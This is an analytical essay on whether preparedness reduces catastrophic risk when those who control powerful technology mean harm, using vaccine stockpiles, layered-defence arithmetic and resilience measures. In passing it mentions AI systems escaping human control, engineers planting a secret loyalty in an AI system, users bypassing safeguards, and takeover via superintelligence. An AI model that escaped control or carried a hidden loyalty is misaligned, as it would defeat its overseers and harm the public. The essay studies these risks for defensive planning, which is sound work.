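# Does preparedness reduce catastrophic risk when those who control powerful technology mean harm?

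## What preparedness, control and harmful aims mean

Preparedness is a society's ability to anticipate, prevent, respond to and recover from a catastrophe. For example, governments store medicines and inspect laboratories, companies test dangerous products before selling them, and towns rehearse evacuations. Nearly all of this work assumes that the people who control a technology and the defences against it want to avoid disaster.

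A vaccine stockpile illustrates the difference. The United States keeps drugs, vaccines and medical supplies in its Strategic National Stockpile, which began in 1999 as a defence against bioterrorism with agents such as smallpox, anthrax and plague. If a laboratory accident released smallpox, there would be good reason to expect the stockpile to help. States would ask for vaccine, and trucks would leave the warehouses once the Secretary of Health and Human Services agreed. According to ASPR's *Stockpile Responses*, a history from the federal office that runs the stockpile, the original aim was to deliver supplies within 12 hours of the federal decision, and the stockpile has since supported more than 65 public health emergency responses.

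Now suppose the same outbreak and the same warehouses, but a Secretary who wants the epidemic. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023) explains that states and localities can ask for supplies, but deployment is at the Secretary's discretion. So when the states ask, the Secretary leaves the vaccine where it is or sends it only to favoured districts, and people die for lack of a vaccine that is as good as it was before. This second case is hypothetical, and a president or a court might well step in.

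### The stages of preparedness

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) uses a narrower definition than the one above. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017) describes knowledge and capacities that let governments, organisations, communities and individuals anticipate disasters, respond to them and recover from them, with contingency planning, stockpiling and field exercises among the examples. Prevention is missing. Researchers who study human extinction put it back in. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence, a layer being one stage of protection that must fail before a catastrophe is complete:

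- Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe strikes at all.
- Response keeps a catastrophe from growing into a global one.
- Resilience lets humanity survive and recover even from a global catastrophe.

The wider definition suits this question better because a harmful official can do damage as early as the prevention stage, by choosing which laboratory to inspect and which warning to ignore. "Resilience" also has a broader everyday meaning, the capacity of people and systems to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, which applies to a city as well as to a species. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the stages overlap. Their scheme counts sending out vaccine as response, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment among its examples of resilience-building.

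All of these frameworks take some account of deliberate harm, but they mostly place the attacker outside the institutions responsible for defence. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides preparedness into prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery, and uses "prevention" to mean stopping acts of terrorism. UNDRR's *Hazard* includes dangers caused by human activity but excludes armed conflict and social instability. In AI policy, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals one, and users bypass a system's safeguards to build biological weapons. The federal government is the defender in all three. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is an exception because its list of challenges to prepare for includes a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence,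 meaning AI far more capable than people.

Preparedness usually assumes that the people who control a risk want to prevent harm, which is reasonable for most disasters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that prevention often works best at the source, since the people who create a risk tend to have the most leverage over it. For example, a laboratory director who fears an accidental release can do more than anyone else to prevent it. If the director wants a release, however, they can use the same leverage to cause one.

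### Who can operate a preparation

A controller is a person or small group with authority over a powerful technology, such as a head of state, a company chief or a senior official. The stages sort preparations by when they work, but if a controller means harm, it matters more who can operate them. Preparations fall into three kinds according to their relation to the controller.

**The controller alone.** The American stockpile is close to a pure case of a preparation that only the controller can use. U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* has two clauses on deployment, and both leave the decision to the Secretary of Health. Under one of them, the Secretary of Homeland Security can consult or make a request. The U.S. Code (2010) instead required the Secretary of Health to deploy the stockpile "as required by the Secretary of Homeland Security", so a second official could compel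 its release. Congress also receives a yearly review of the stockpile's contents, which may expose neglect but does not let Congress release doses during an epidemic. Emergency powers, the extra legal authority an executive receives during a crisis, are usually a preparation of the same kind.

Families store food, hospitals train their own staff, and towns maintain their own wells. FEMA describes its national goal as a set of capabilities "across the whole community", and much of that community prepares without waiting for orders from the national government. A controller who wants to disable these preparations has to obstruct a great many people. *No Place to Hide*, a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, finds decentralisation among the most common sources of resilience, because it guards against single points of failure. But the protection is incomplete, because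 some local preparations still depend on the centre. A clinic with trained nurses needs vaccine from elsewhere, and the same review also counts good governance among the common sources of resilience.

**A body that can act against the controller** holds a check. A check is someone else's power to see, delay, veto or reverse what the controller does. For example, a court can strike down an order, and an inspector with the right powers can close a plant. Checks sometimes exist by accident. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) recount how a Soviet submarine's captain and political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo in October 1962. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. They write that the torpedo would have launched on any other Soviet submarine in those waters.

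The global cholera vaccine stockpile shows how a medical reserve can have a built-in check. An International Coordinating Group decides on each release, so no health minister controls it. The group's members are the Red Cross federation (IFRC), Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the UN children's agency UNICEF and the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Oral Cholera vaccine stockpile* sets out the procedure. The secretariat passes a country's request to the four members within a day, and the group decides within two working days of having the information it needs. The manufacturers hold the vaccine until then, and UNICEF organises delivery within seven days of approval.

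But the procedure starts with a request from the country, and a government that wants the epidemic can decline to ask. The four agencies therefore protect a population against a corrupt official on the releasing side, but much less against its own rulers. Who can operate the safeguard thus depends on who the controller is. The old American rule had the same weakness. A second cabinet member might have overruled a malicious Secretary of Health, but both served under the same president.

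An independent layer is one that the controller cannot switch off, redirect or corrupt alone. Preparations held by many different people can provide one, and so can an institution with the power to check the controller. A town's food store reduces the harm but leaves the controller in place, while a court or legislature may be able to stop the controller if it survives the attempt. Three layers that answer to one person can all fail because of one decision, so counting layers is of little use without knowing whether they are independent.

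### Controllers and outsiders

An outsider is someone who controls neither the technology nor the defences but may obtain or misuse the technology. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a standard example. In March 1995 its members released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, by Hendrycks and colleagues' count. The state's police, hospitals and emergency crews all wanted to limit the harm, and preparedness against outsiders can usually rely on such support.

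"Outsider" and "controller" describe positions, and people can move between them. In the theft scenario in Wasil and colleagues, a foreign actor steals a system's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The theft turns the actor from an outsider into a controller of the technology, because it now has a working copy it can run without the developer's permission. It does not control the victim country's defences, so the victim can still use its stockpile. A foreign government that steals a system is in a stronger position towards its own population, because at home it controls both the technology and the defences.

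Besides stealing a technology, an outsider can gain control by winning an election, buying a company or rising through its ranks. An engineer might become an unnoticed controller by giving an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. People can also control one thing and be outsiders to another. The head of an AI company, for example, may control every safeguard inside the company but have no say over government inspectors. Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, makes the distinction between controllers and outsiders even less clear, because once thousands of people can run a system, each controls a copy but few control any defences.

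Movement between categories matters for planning. Strong security against theft keeps outsiders from becoming controllers, but it does nothing to stop people who already control the technology from misusing it.

### Grades of harmful aims

Harmful aims are goals that involve mass harm or illegitimate power, either as an end or as an accepted means. People who want very different things can therefore have harmful aims.

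Some people with harmful aims want the harm itself. The most obvious source of this wish is malevolence, a lasting disposition to harm or exploit others, which psychologists study through the traits of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism. However, a malevolent person may be content to exploit others and have no interest in catastrophe.

Ideological fanatics accept or seek mass death because their creed requires it, whether or not they enjoy the suffering. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Aum Shinrikyo's motive was to bring about the end of the world. That puts the cult near the extreme, since most fanatical movements expect some believers to survive and inherit what is left.

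A third sort of controller pursues power above all else and is willing to cause mass harm to others to get it. A typical move is the self-coup, in which a leader already in office tries to take power beyond the office's legal limits. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar point about war, in which the parties usually intend harm only as a means.

Recklessness falls outside the definition, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it "can be equally dangerous". They imagine a research team that publishes a biological AI system in the hope of saving lives and gives a tool to someone who wants a weapon. The death toll might be the same, but reckless leaders act differently from malicious ones once the damage begins. A Secretary of Health who ignored years of warnings about laboratory safety will still open the stockpile when people fall ill, unlike one who wanted the epidemic. In practice,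 recklessness and malice can be hard to tell apart. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that fear of blame leads people to conceal risks. In its first weeks, such a cover-up may look much like sabotage.

The grades matter because they change which defences can work. A power-seeker wants a society to rule, with soldiers, taxpayers and doctors, so even a ruthless one has some reason to stop an epidemic before it reaches them. A power-seeker also has something to lose, so a credible threat of defeat, prison or lost office may deter an attack. Neither consideration restrains someone who wants destruction, who may also study the defences in order to defeat them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that actors who deliberately try to leave no survivors can anticipate survival plans and respond to them. Fanatics fall somewhere between, depending on whether their creed needs a living community.

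A person's place in this ordering can change. A ruler who expects to be killed on leaving office has little left to lose, so deterrence weakens just when the ruler is most dangerous. Power-seekers can also be dangerous, since someone who wants society to survive may still want a large part of it dead, or may withhold medicine from a rebellious province.

### Four combinations and four views

Preparedness and the controller's aims can vary separately, which gives four combinations.

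| | The controller means well | The controller has harmful aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepared society** | Accidents and outsiders' attacks seldom grow into catastrophes, because the people in charge use the defences. | Disputed. The controller can withhold or misuse some preparations, while those in other hands may still limit the harm. |
| **Unprepared society** | Much depends on luck. The controller wants to help and has little to help with. | Few defences stand in the way, but the controller also lacks the stockpiles, surveillance and emergency powers that preparation would have provided. |

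In the left-hand column, preparation clearly helps, apart from its cost. In the right-hand column, where the ruler is harmful, it is less clear whether preparations make the population safer, and this probably depends on which ones it has. Full warehouses controlled by one official could leave people no better off, or worse off if the official uses the contents to reward obedience. Food in private cellars should help at least a little against any ruler. A court with power over the official helps as long as the official obeys it.

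Four views explain that column differently. On the resilience view, a society that can absorb shocks and recover from them protects its people whatever the controllers intend. On an opposing view, preparation strengthens a harmful ruler, who inherits every stockpile, surveillance system and emergency power that well-meaning predecessors built. On a third view, safety depends on keeping the technology and its defences out of any single person's hands. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* follows this reasoning when it proposes spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties. On the fourth view, the right people must be in charge. The same paper supports this view by urging steps to make the politicians and company chiefs with most power over superintelligence responsible, competent and accountable.

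## How protection works against chance, against an opponent and against one's own controller

How much a preparation protects people depends partly on whether the threat can react to it. Whether a flood comes doesn't depend on where a town has built its walls. A terrorist group can look for a gap in the walls, and a harmful controller can order the gates left open. Researchers have modeled floods and terrorist attacks mathematically for years. Their models are fairly easy to extend to a harmful controller, but the results show that much of the advice that holds for floods and terrorists fails in that case.

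### Dividing a budget between two towns

In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) asked how a defender should divide a limited budget among several sites when damage falls at random and when an adversary chooses the target. They assumed that protection grows in proportion to spending. If damage is random, the defender should concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most effect. An adversary will strike the most exposed sites, so a defender facing one should spread the money to reduce the damage there.

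Suppose that one disaster will strike either town A, with probability 0.9, or town B, with probability 0.1, and do 100 units of damage. The government has enough protection to remove 50 units of damage and can divide it between the towns as it likes.

If the government spends everything on A, a disaster there does 50 units of damage, while one in B still does 100. The expected loss is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55, the lowest the government can achieve. But an opponent who wants the most damage and can see the defences attacks B, and the loss is 100, the same as with no defences. Spending 25 on each town leaves a loss of 75 whichever town is hit. Compared with spending everything on A, the even split raises the expected loss from chance disasters by 20 units and lowers the loss from an opponent's attack by 25.

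Officials commonly share money out in proportion to risk, which Golany and colleagues find matches neither the solution for chance nor the one for an opponent. Here, that would put 45 units into A and 5 into B, for a loss of 59 against chance and 95 against an opponent. Levelling the exposure doesn't always mean equal shares. If B could lose at most 60, a government facing an opponent should put 45 into A and 5 into B, which leaves 55 exposed in each.

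A government may not know which kind of threat it faces. In the original example, concentrating on A gives the lower expected loss if the chance of facing an opponent is below 4 in 9, or about 44%. Above that, the even split is better.

Levelling also requires some idea of what the attacker wants. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, finds that the defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even when the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss. The two can differ a lot. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, suggests that terrorists may value a monument such as the Statue of Liberty out of proportion to the deaths and economic damage an attack there would cause. A defender unsure of these preferences has reason to hedge. Bier argues that nobody would advise the United States to spend its whole security budget on smallpox, because attackers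 may lack access to the virus or may fear an epidemic in their own communities.

### Attackers who adapt

In the two-town example, the opponent chooses the target, but how hard they try is fixed. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose the effort too. In one version of their model, the defender invests first, and the attacker then sees the defences and decides how much effort an attack is worth. Stronger defences make success less likely, which may lead the attacker either to ease off or to try harder.

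One of their examples puts the chance of damage at a ÷ [10(a + d + c)], where a is the attacker's effort, d is the spending on defence and c is the site's initial security. Suppose c is 1, success is worth 500 units to the attacker and each unit of effort costs 1. If the defender spends nothing, the attacker's best effort is about 6, and the chance of damage is about 8.6%. If the defender spends 11.5, the attacker's best effort roughly doubles, to 12.5. The chance of damage still falls, to 5%, but a planner who expected the effort to stay at 6 would have predicted 3.3%. As spending rises above 11.5, the attacker's best effort falls, and at 49 an attack is no longer worth making.

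This kind of deterrence only works if the attacker can see the defences. When the two sides choose without knowing each other's choice, Zhuang and Bier find no equilibrium in which a defender pays to protect a site and the attacker stays away completely. They conclude that defenders should generally advertise their investments, and Bier likewise finds that the defender prefers a public allocation to a secret one. But *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) describes a dilemma for defenders who know better than the attacker which of their sites are weak, since spending heavily on a weak site may reveal the weakness.

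Attackers can also go elsewhere. In Bier's model a site can be "too secure", meaning that an attack on it is so unlikely to succeed that attackers turn to a place whose loss would hurt more. A defender who can't improve the weaker site might then do better to waste money than to spend it on the stronger one. Bier therefore criticises the American rule that guaranteed every state 0.75% of the federal grants for state terrorism preparedness, whatever its size or risk. A central defender does better in the model for the same reason, because a town that looks after only itself has no reason to consider the attacks it diverts to its neighbours.

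### Defences that help against more than one threat

Some defences do not require choosing a site. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes spending on borders, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protects every site if it succeeds. Suppose the government in the two-town example could spend its whole budget on a warning system that removes 30 units of damage wherever the disaster strikes. The loss would be 70 whether the threat was chance or an opponent. That is better than the even split in both cases, though concentrating on A is still better if chance is the only threat.

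Powell also considers threats that are partly strategic and partly natural, such as disease, which can come from a bioterrorist or an ordinary outbreak. An isolation ward is useful in either case. American civil defence also began to cover both kinds of threat in the 1970s, when money was short and interest in preparing for war had faded. According to the trade journal Domestic Preparedness, it became "dual use", aimed at natural disasters as well as military attack.

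Zhuang and Bier give a further reason for such measures. As the number of targets grows, an attacker has more undefended targets to switch to, so hardening each one against terrorism protects less. Protection against natural disasters and measures that work against all hazards become relatively more attractive. They suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism, but they exempt intelligence and border security from this criticism. They offer their findings as qualitative guidance because the quantities in the model are hard to estimate and the model assumes that each side knows what the other values.

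In *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, Bier and Gutfraind (2019) call a system defensible if a modest investment greatly reduces the damage from an attack or accident. They propose measuring defensibility as the value that a given investment saves, divided by the value of the whole system before the attack. If towns A and B are worth 100 units each, the best use of the budget saves 45 of the 200 units against chance, a defensibility of 0.225, but only 25 against an opponent, a defensibility of 0.125. Where defensibility is low, they advise deterrence or emergency response instead.

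### When one person makes all the moves

In all of this work, the defender wants less damage and the attacker wants more. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, a set of models for American security spending, specifies the order of moves. The government invests in defences, terrorists observe them and attack, and the government then limits the harm with whatever it has prepared. If the controller is the attacker, the same person invests in the defences, carries out the attack and controls the response.

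The table adds such a controller to the two-town example. It assumes that the controller can cancel any protection before causing the disaster.

| How the government divides the 50 units | Expected loss from chance | Loss from an opponent | Loss from the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on A, nothing on B | 55 | 100 | 100 |
| 45 on A, 5 on B | 59 | 95 | 100 |
| 25 on each | 75 | 75 | 100 |

The last column is the same in every row, and Bier and Gutfraind's index of defensibility is zero. Protection that the controller can't cancel would help. If the residents of each town owned 10 of its 25 units of protection and the controller couldn't take them away, the loss would be 90.

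Advice on defending against outsiders can therefore mislead when the threat is the controller. Central allocation of defences is efficient against a terrorist, but it gives one official the power to leave a town exposed. Advertising the defences may deter an outsider, but a controller already knows the published plans and probably the secret ones. Zhuang and Bier stress the value of intelligence about what an attacker will do next, but an intelligence service that reports to the controller is badly placed to warn anyone else. The controller often commands the emergency response too, which is the fallback when hardening achieves little.

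Work on AI risk also often assumes that the defender means no harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts risks by whether anyone intends the harm. The measures it suggests against intentional harm include checking who the customers are, detecting malicious use and securing the model. A company chief with harmful aims could be in charge of all three.

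### Layers and common causes

A single defence rarely has to do all the work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues express their three layers as a formula for the chance that a given risk causes human extinction within some period:

p = c × g × e

Here c, g and e are the chances that the risk gets past prevention, response and resilience in turn. The same reasoning works for smaller catastrophes with several layers of protection.

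Halving any one of the three numbers halves the total risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which number they can halve the most times with the money available, rather than which they can lower by the most percentage points. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1, because an impact bad enough to be a catastrophe would almost certainly be a global one. Spending on response would do little, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. But if every layer has a decent chance of stopping a risk, a large budget should be spread across all three, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

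The formula is correct even when the layers depend on one another, because g and e are each the chance that a layer fails given that the earlier ones already have. The problem arises when someone estimates each layer's failure rate from ordinary accidents and multiplies the results, which assumes that the layers fail independently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers, but they give examples. One is a power-cut response plan stored on a computer. Another is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing and departing planes on separate routes.

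Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several protections that were supposed to back each other up. A harmful controller is a common cause that is especially hard to protect against. An official with authority over two warehouses can close both and choose when to do it, whereas a flood that ruins one may happen to spare the other if it is on higher ground.

### A small chance of a harmful controller

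Such a controller can have a surprisingly large effect on the total risk. Suppose that prevention, response and resilience each have a 0.1 chance of failing over some period, and that they fail independently. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a study. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now add a 1% chance that the controller means harm. Assume that a harmful controller always tries to cause the catastrophe, can disable all three layers and therefore always succeeds. In the other 99% of cases the layers work as before. The risk is then

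0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099

or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the original figure. Roughly nine-tenths of it comes from the controller.

Reducing each layer's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the risk from accidents and outsiders by seven-eighths. But the controller still has a 0.01 chance of switching everything off, so the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01%, which is only about 8% lower than before. Adding a fourth layer under the same controller instead, also with a failure rate of 0.1, gives almost the same result.

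The alternative is to make one layer independent of the controller without improving it. The layer still fails one time in ten, but the controller can't switch it off. A harmful controller now succeeds only one time in ten, and the total risk falls by about 82%, to 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00199, or about 0.2%. Making a second layer independent brings the total reduction to about 90%, so most of the reduction comes from the first.

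### Changing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the 1%. The table below varies it and keeps everything else the same.

| Chance of a harmful controller | Total risk at the start | Cut from halving all three failure rates | Cut from making one layer independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 80% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 8% | 82% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 1% | 89% |

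The two strategies are about equally good when the chance of a harmful controller is 0.1%, which is also the chance that all three layers fail by themselves. Ordinary improvements matter more if harmful controllers are much rarer than that, and independence matters more if they are much more common. These figures are for a single controller, and the chance that at least one means harm would normally rise with the number of controllers.

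Some harmful controllers never try to cause a catastrophe. If only one in ten tries, a 1% chance of a harmful controller has the same effect as a 0.1% chance of one who always tries, so the second row applies. The rows near the top of the table may therefore still apply for someone who thinks malevolent leaders are fairly common but very few of them want mass death.

The independent layer might also fail more often than the example assumes. A failure rate of 0.1 may be reasonable for a food store in a flood but far too optimistic for a court that a president has decided to destroy. If the layer fails half the time against a deliberate attack, making it independent cuts the total risk by about 45% instead of 82%. If it fails nine times out of ten, the cut is about 9%, still slightly more than the cut from halving all three failure rates.

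Independence can also make a layer less effective in ordinary emergencies, for example when two agencies have to agree before anyone can act. If this doubles the layer's failure rate to 0.2 against every threat, making the layer independent still cuts the risk by about 64% when the chance of a harmful controller is 1%. When that chance is 0.01%, independence nearly doubles the risk, because the delay causes more deaths than the protection prevents. The case for independent layers therefore depends on a judgement about how likely harmful controllers are, and a person who trusts the controllers can reasonably reject it.

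Finally, the layers may share a cause of failure other than their controller. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that a huge flood disables all three layers, whoever is in charge. The total risk rises to about 1.6%. A layer that is independent of the controller but not of the flood then cuts the risk by about 56%. A town's private food stores, for example, may be safe from a corrupt official but lie in the same valley as the government warehouse.

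### Deterrence, detection and added power

The three-layer calculation leaves out deterrence. A power-seeking official might try to seize control if sure of success but hold back if the odds were only one in ten. In that case, an independent layer prevents some attempts and defeats most of the rest, so the 82% is an underestimate. If the layer deterred every harmful controller, the risk would return to 0.1%. But the attacker in Zhuang and Bier's model sometimes responds to a stronger defence by trying harder, and a controller might likewise attack the independent layer first.

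The calculation also assumes that the controller's aims are fixed and hidden, so it leaves out detection. But each failure is evidence that the controller means harm. With the original numbers, the chance of a harmful controller is 1% before anything goes wrong, about 9% once prevention has failed, and about 50% once response has failed as well, since a harmful controller always produces this pattern and bad luck produces it only 1% of the time. The last layer then has a more than 50% chance of failing, rather than 10%. By this point the people who run it have good reason to stop taking orders from the top, if they have noticed the pattern and are able to refuse. Earlier detection would help more. Screening that kept out half of all harmful controllers would cut the total risk by about 45% without changing any of the layers.

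**Preparation can add to the controller's power.** The calculation leaves this out by assuming that a better layer is at worst useless against a harmful controller, and this is the most troubling omission for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with more preparedness. Suppose the government halves all three failure rates by giving the controller more surveillance and wider emergency powers, and these powers make an attempt at mass harm more tempting or more feasible. If the chance of such an attempt rises from 1% to just under 1.1%, the whole benefit disappears. Any larger increase leaves the population in more danger than before, even though every layer now works better against accidents and outsiders.

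## The view that resilience protects whatever the controllers intend

On the resilience view, the layers of protection that a controller can't switch off can include an air filter in a classroom, a box of masks in a cupboard or a copy of a hospital's records on a disk in the basement, as well as courts and rival agencies. A court has to establish that an official is abusing power before it can act. Nobody has to judge anyone's character for a filter to work, because it removes a virus from the air whether the virus came from an animal market, a cult or a government laboratory.

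### Defence without trust in the people in charge

Buterin (2025), who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, puts this view most directly in *d/acc*. He wants technology that keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". The abbreviation stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. That means inventors should speed up the technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choose the ones that don't hand more power to a central authority.

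He expects either a constant risk of catastrophe or a ruler who offers protection and then never gives up power where attack is easier than defence. He also thinks that when one authority runs good defences, that authority can itself be the danger. In one of his examples, which involves no malice, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air, but people who were already filtering their air didn't have to wait for it to do so.

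In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favor resilience, but more because of uncertainty about AI than distrust of rulers. They argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events. They therefore think governments should prefer measures that still help if their assumptions are wrong. These include a free press, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and several regulators instead of one. They also want control held at the lowest level that works, usually by the people who use a system rather than the government or the developer. They admit that open models and competing regulators could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever exists.

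Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, ask what society can do once people have a dangerous AI capability. Part of their reason is that AI models become cheaper to train. OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. They group the possible measures by whether they avoid the harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal its designs. The company can avoid some attempts by making staff contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and by requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a successful theft by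 keeping false documents among the real ones.

This example looks different if the thief is the head of the company. The head has the contact details, probably knows which documents are false, and can order the training to stop. Only the need for the colleague's approval might still stop the head, provided the head can't overrule the colleague. Bernardi and colleagues did not make a mistake here, since they were writing mainly about outsiders and about AI systems that gradually take over decisions. But only some forms of adaptation protect against a controller.

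The same is true of the "adaptation buffer" that Toner, an AI policy researcher, describes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first AI system with a new ability is usually very expensive, but the cost of reproducing that ability then falls quickly. The buffer is the time between the first system and the ability becoming widely available, during which society knows what is coming and can prepare. Good forecasts make the buffer longer, because preparation can start before the first system exists. Modest delays in releasing models openly also lengthen it, though how far to restrict access is disputed.

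A controller who means harm can act before the buffer runs out. Suppose experts foresee in January that AI will soon help novices to attack power grids, a company builds the first such system in June, and anyone can download an equivalent the following June. Grid operators have 17 months to prepare for outsiders but only five to prepare for the head of the company, or none if nobody foresaw the ability.

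### Clean air, masks and early warning

Airborne diseases spread when people breathe in particles that others have breathed out. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, a filter catches the particles, and a well-fitting mask catches them before they reach the lungs. All three work without anyone having to identify the germ first. Infected people shed traces of a virus into the sewers, sometimes before they feel ill enough to see a doctor, so a laboratory that tests wastewater can notice an outbreak before hospitals do and give people more time to act.

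Buterin imagines these defences working together in 2042, after wastewater monitoring has caught two outbreaks. When a third gets through, filtering slows its spread in the buildings where people meet, and pocket devices detect the virus in the air. About 60% of people wear masks and stay at home when the devices and tests indicate they should, and the disease disappears within two months.

The story is fiction, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work and where a controller could break it. Suppose each infected person would infect 3 others if nobody did anything. An outbreak shrinks when that number falls below 1. If filters halve the spread, the number falls to 1.5. If 60% of infected people also get a warning in time and stay home without infecting anyone, it falls to 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the outbreak dies out.

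If the controller runs half of the filters and switches them off, the remaining filters cut the spread by a quarter, and the number rises to 3 × 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.9. The outbreak still shrinks. If the controller instead leaves the filters on but suppresses the warnings, so that only 20% of infected people stay at home, the number is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 and the outbreak grows. In this invented case, suppressing the warnings does more damage than switching off half of the filters.

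The example is also fairly realistic about who controls each defence. Households can run their own filters and keep their own masks, and to stop them a ruler would have to search millions of homes, cut the electricity or block the supply of replacements. But a ministry can switch off school filters with one order. Wastewater monitoring is even more vulnerable to interference, since it needs access to the sewers, a laboratory and permission to publish. Buterin's answer is to gather readings from thousands of private devices, using cryptography that lets owners contribute data without exposing it to other uses. He would also like open-source vaccines that any modern medical facility could make, but he concedes that today's leading vaccine projects are proprietary.

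Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment for rapid distribution. If an official means harm, masks are safer in people's homes than in a central warehouse like the ones that hold the American vaccine stockpile.

Another popular group of measures is almost useless against a controller. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight Institute, points out that a biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. It therefore recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These are sensible obstacles for a terrorist, but the head of a state weapons laboratory already has the materials, equipment and staff. Defence against that person has to begin much closer to the victims.

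There is little evidence on how well these measures work. Buterin reported in 2025 that more people were recognising the value of healthy indoor air and that open-source vaccines were progressing, but he gave no figures for infections prevented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and adds that AI may increase it. That judgement covers the whole field rather than air filters in particular. Filters might work well against a known virus but less well against one designed to spread despite them.

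### Patches, backups and proofs

Computer systems have similar defences. A patch corrects a flaw before attackers use it, or at least before they use it again. A backup lets a hospital restore its records after an attacker has encrypted or deleted them, provided that someone has tested the backup and the attacker couldn't reach it. Programmers can go further with formal verification, in which they specify exactly what software must and must not do, then prove mathematically that the code always meets that specification.

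A backup on a disconnected disk is about as independent of the controllers as a mask in a cupboard, but a backup with a cloud company is less so if the company can lock the account. Patches are worse than either because they usually come from the software's maker, whose chief could withhold one or send a harmful one to every customer at once. Customers who refuse updates avoid that danger but keep the old flaws. Open-source code reduces the problem, since other people can inspect an update or write their own.

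Nobody can revoke a proof that a program meets its specification, and anyone with the code and a proof checker can confirm it without asking the maker. But the proof covers only that program and only the properties its programmers specified. A controller can install a different program, and a government can announce a false total even if its voting machines have been proved to add up votes correctly.

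Kapoor and Narayanan are optimistic about cyber defence because of its history. For years, free tools have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that when worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds took down leading websites. They expect AI to bring another rough transition, with schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at most risk.

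*Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) is more pessimistic. It expects attackers to keep their advantage even as defensive systems improve. A defender has to protect everything, avoid false alarms and keep the system running, while an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw and can use AI agents to try many approaches at once. This claim, too, is argued rather than measured. Both accounts could be right about different defenders. A large software company can search its own code with the latest AI before releasing it, whereas a rural hospital may run a ten-year-old system that nobody patches. Backups matter most for the hospital, because they help even if it never noticed the attack.

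Researchers are still working out how to measure the resilience of a whole society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces a survey in which 409 people in 57 countries reported how prepared they believed their defences were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of a society's resilience and vulnerability to advanced AI, but it starts by defining those terms. Neither provides a way to estimate how many lives a country's resilience would save against an outsider, let alone against the head of its own government.

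### Who pays for the defences

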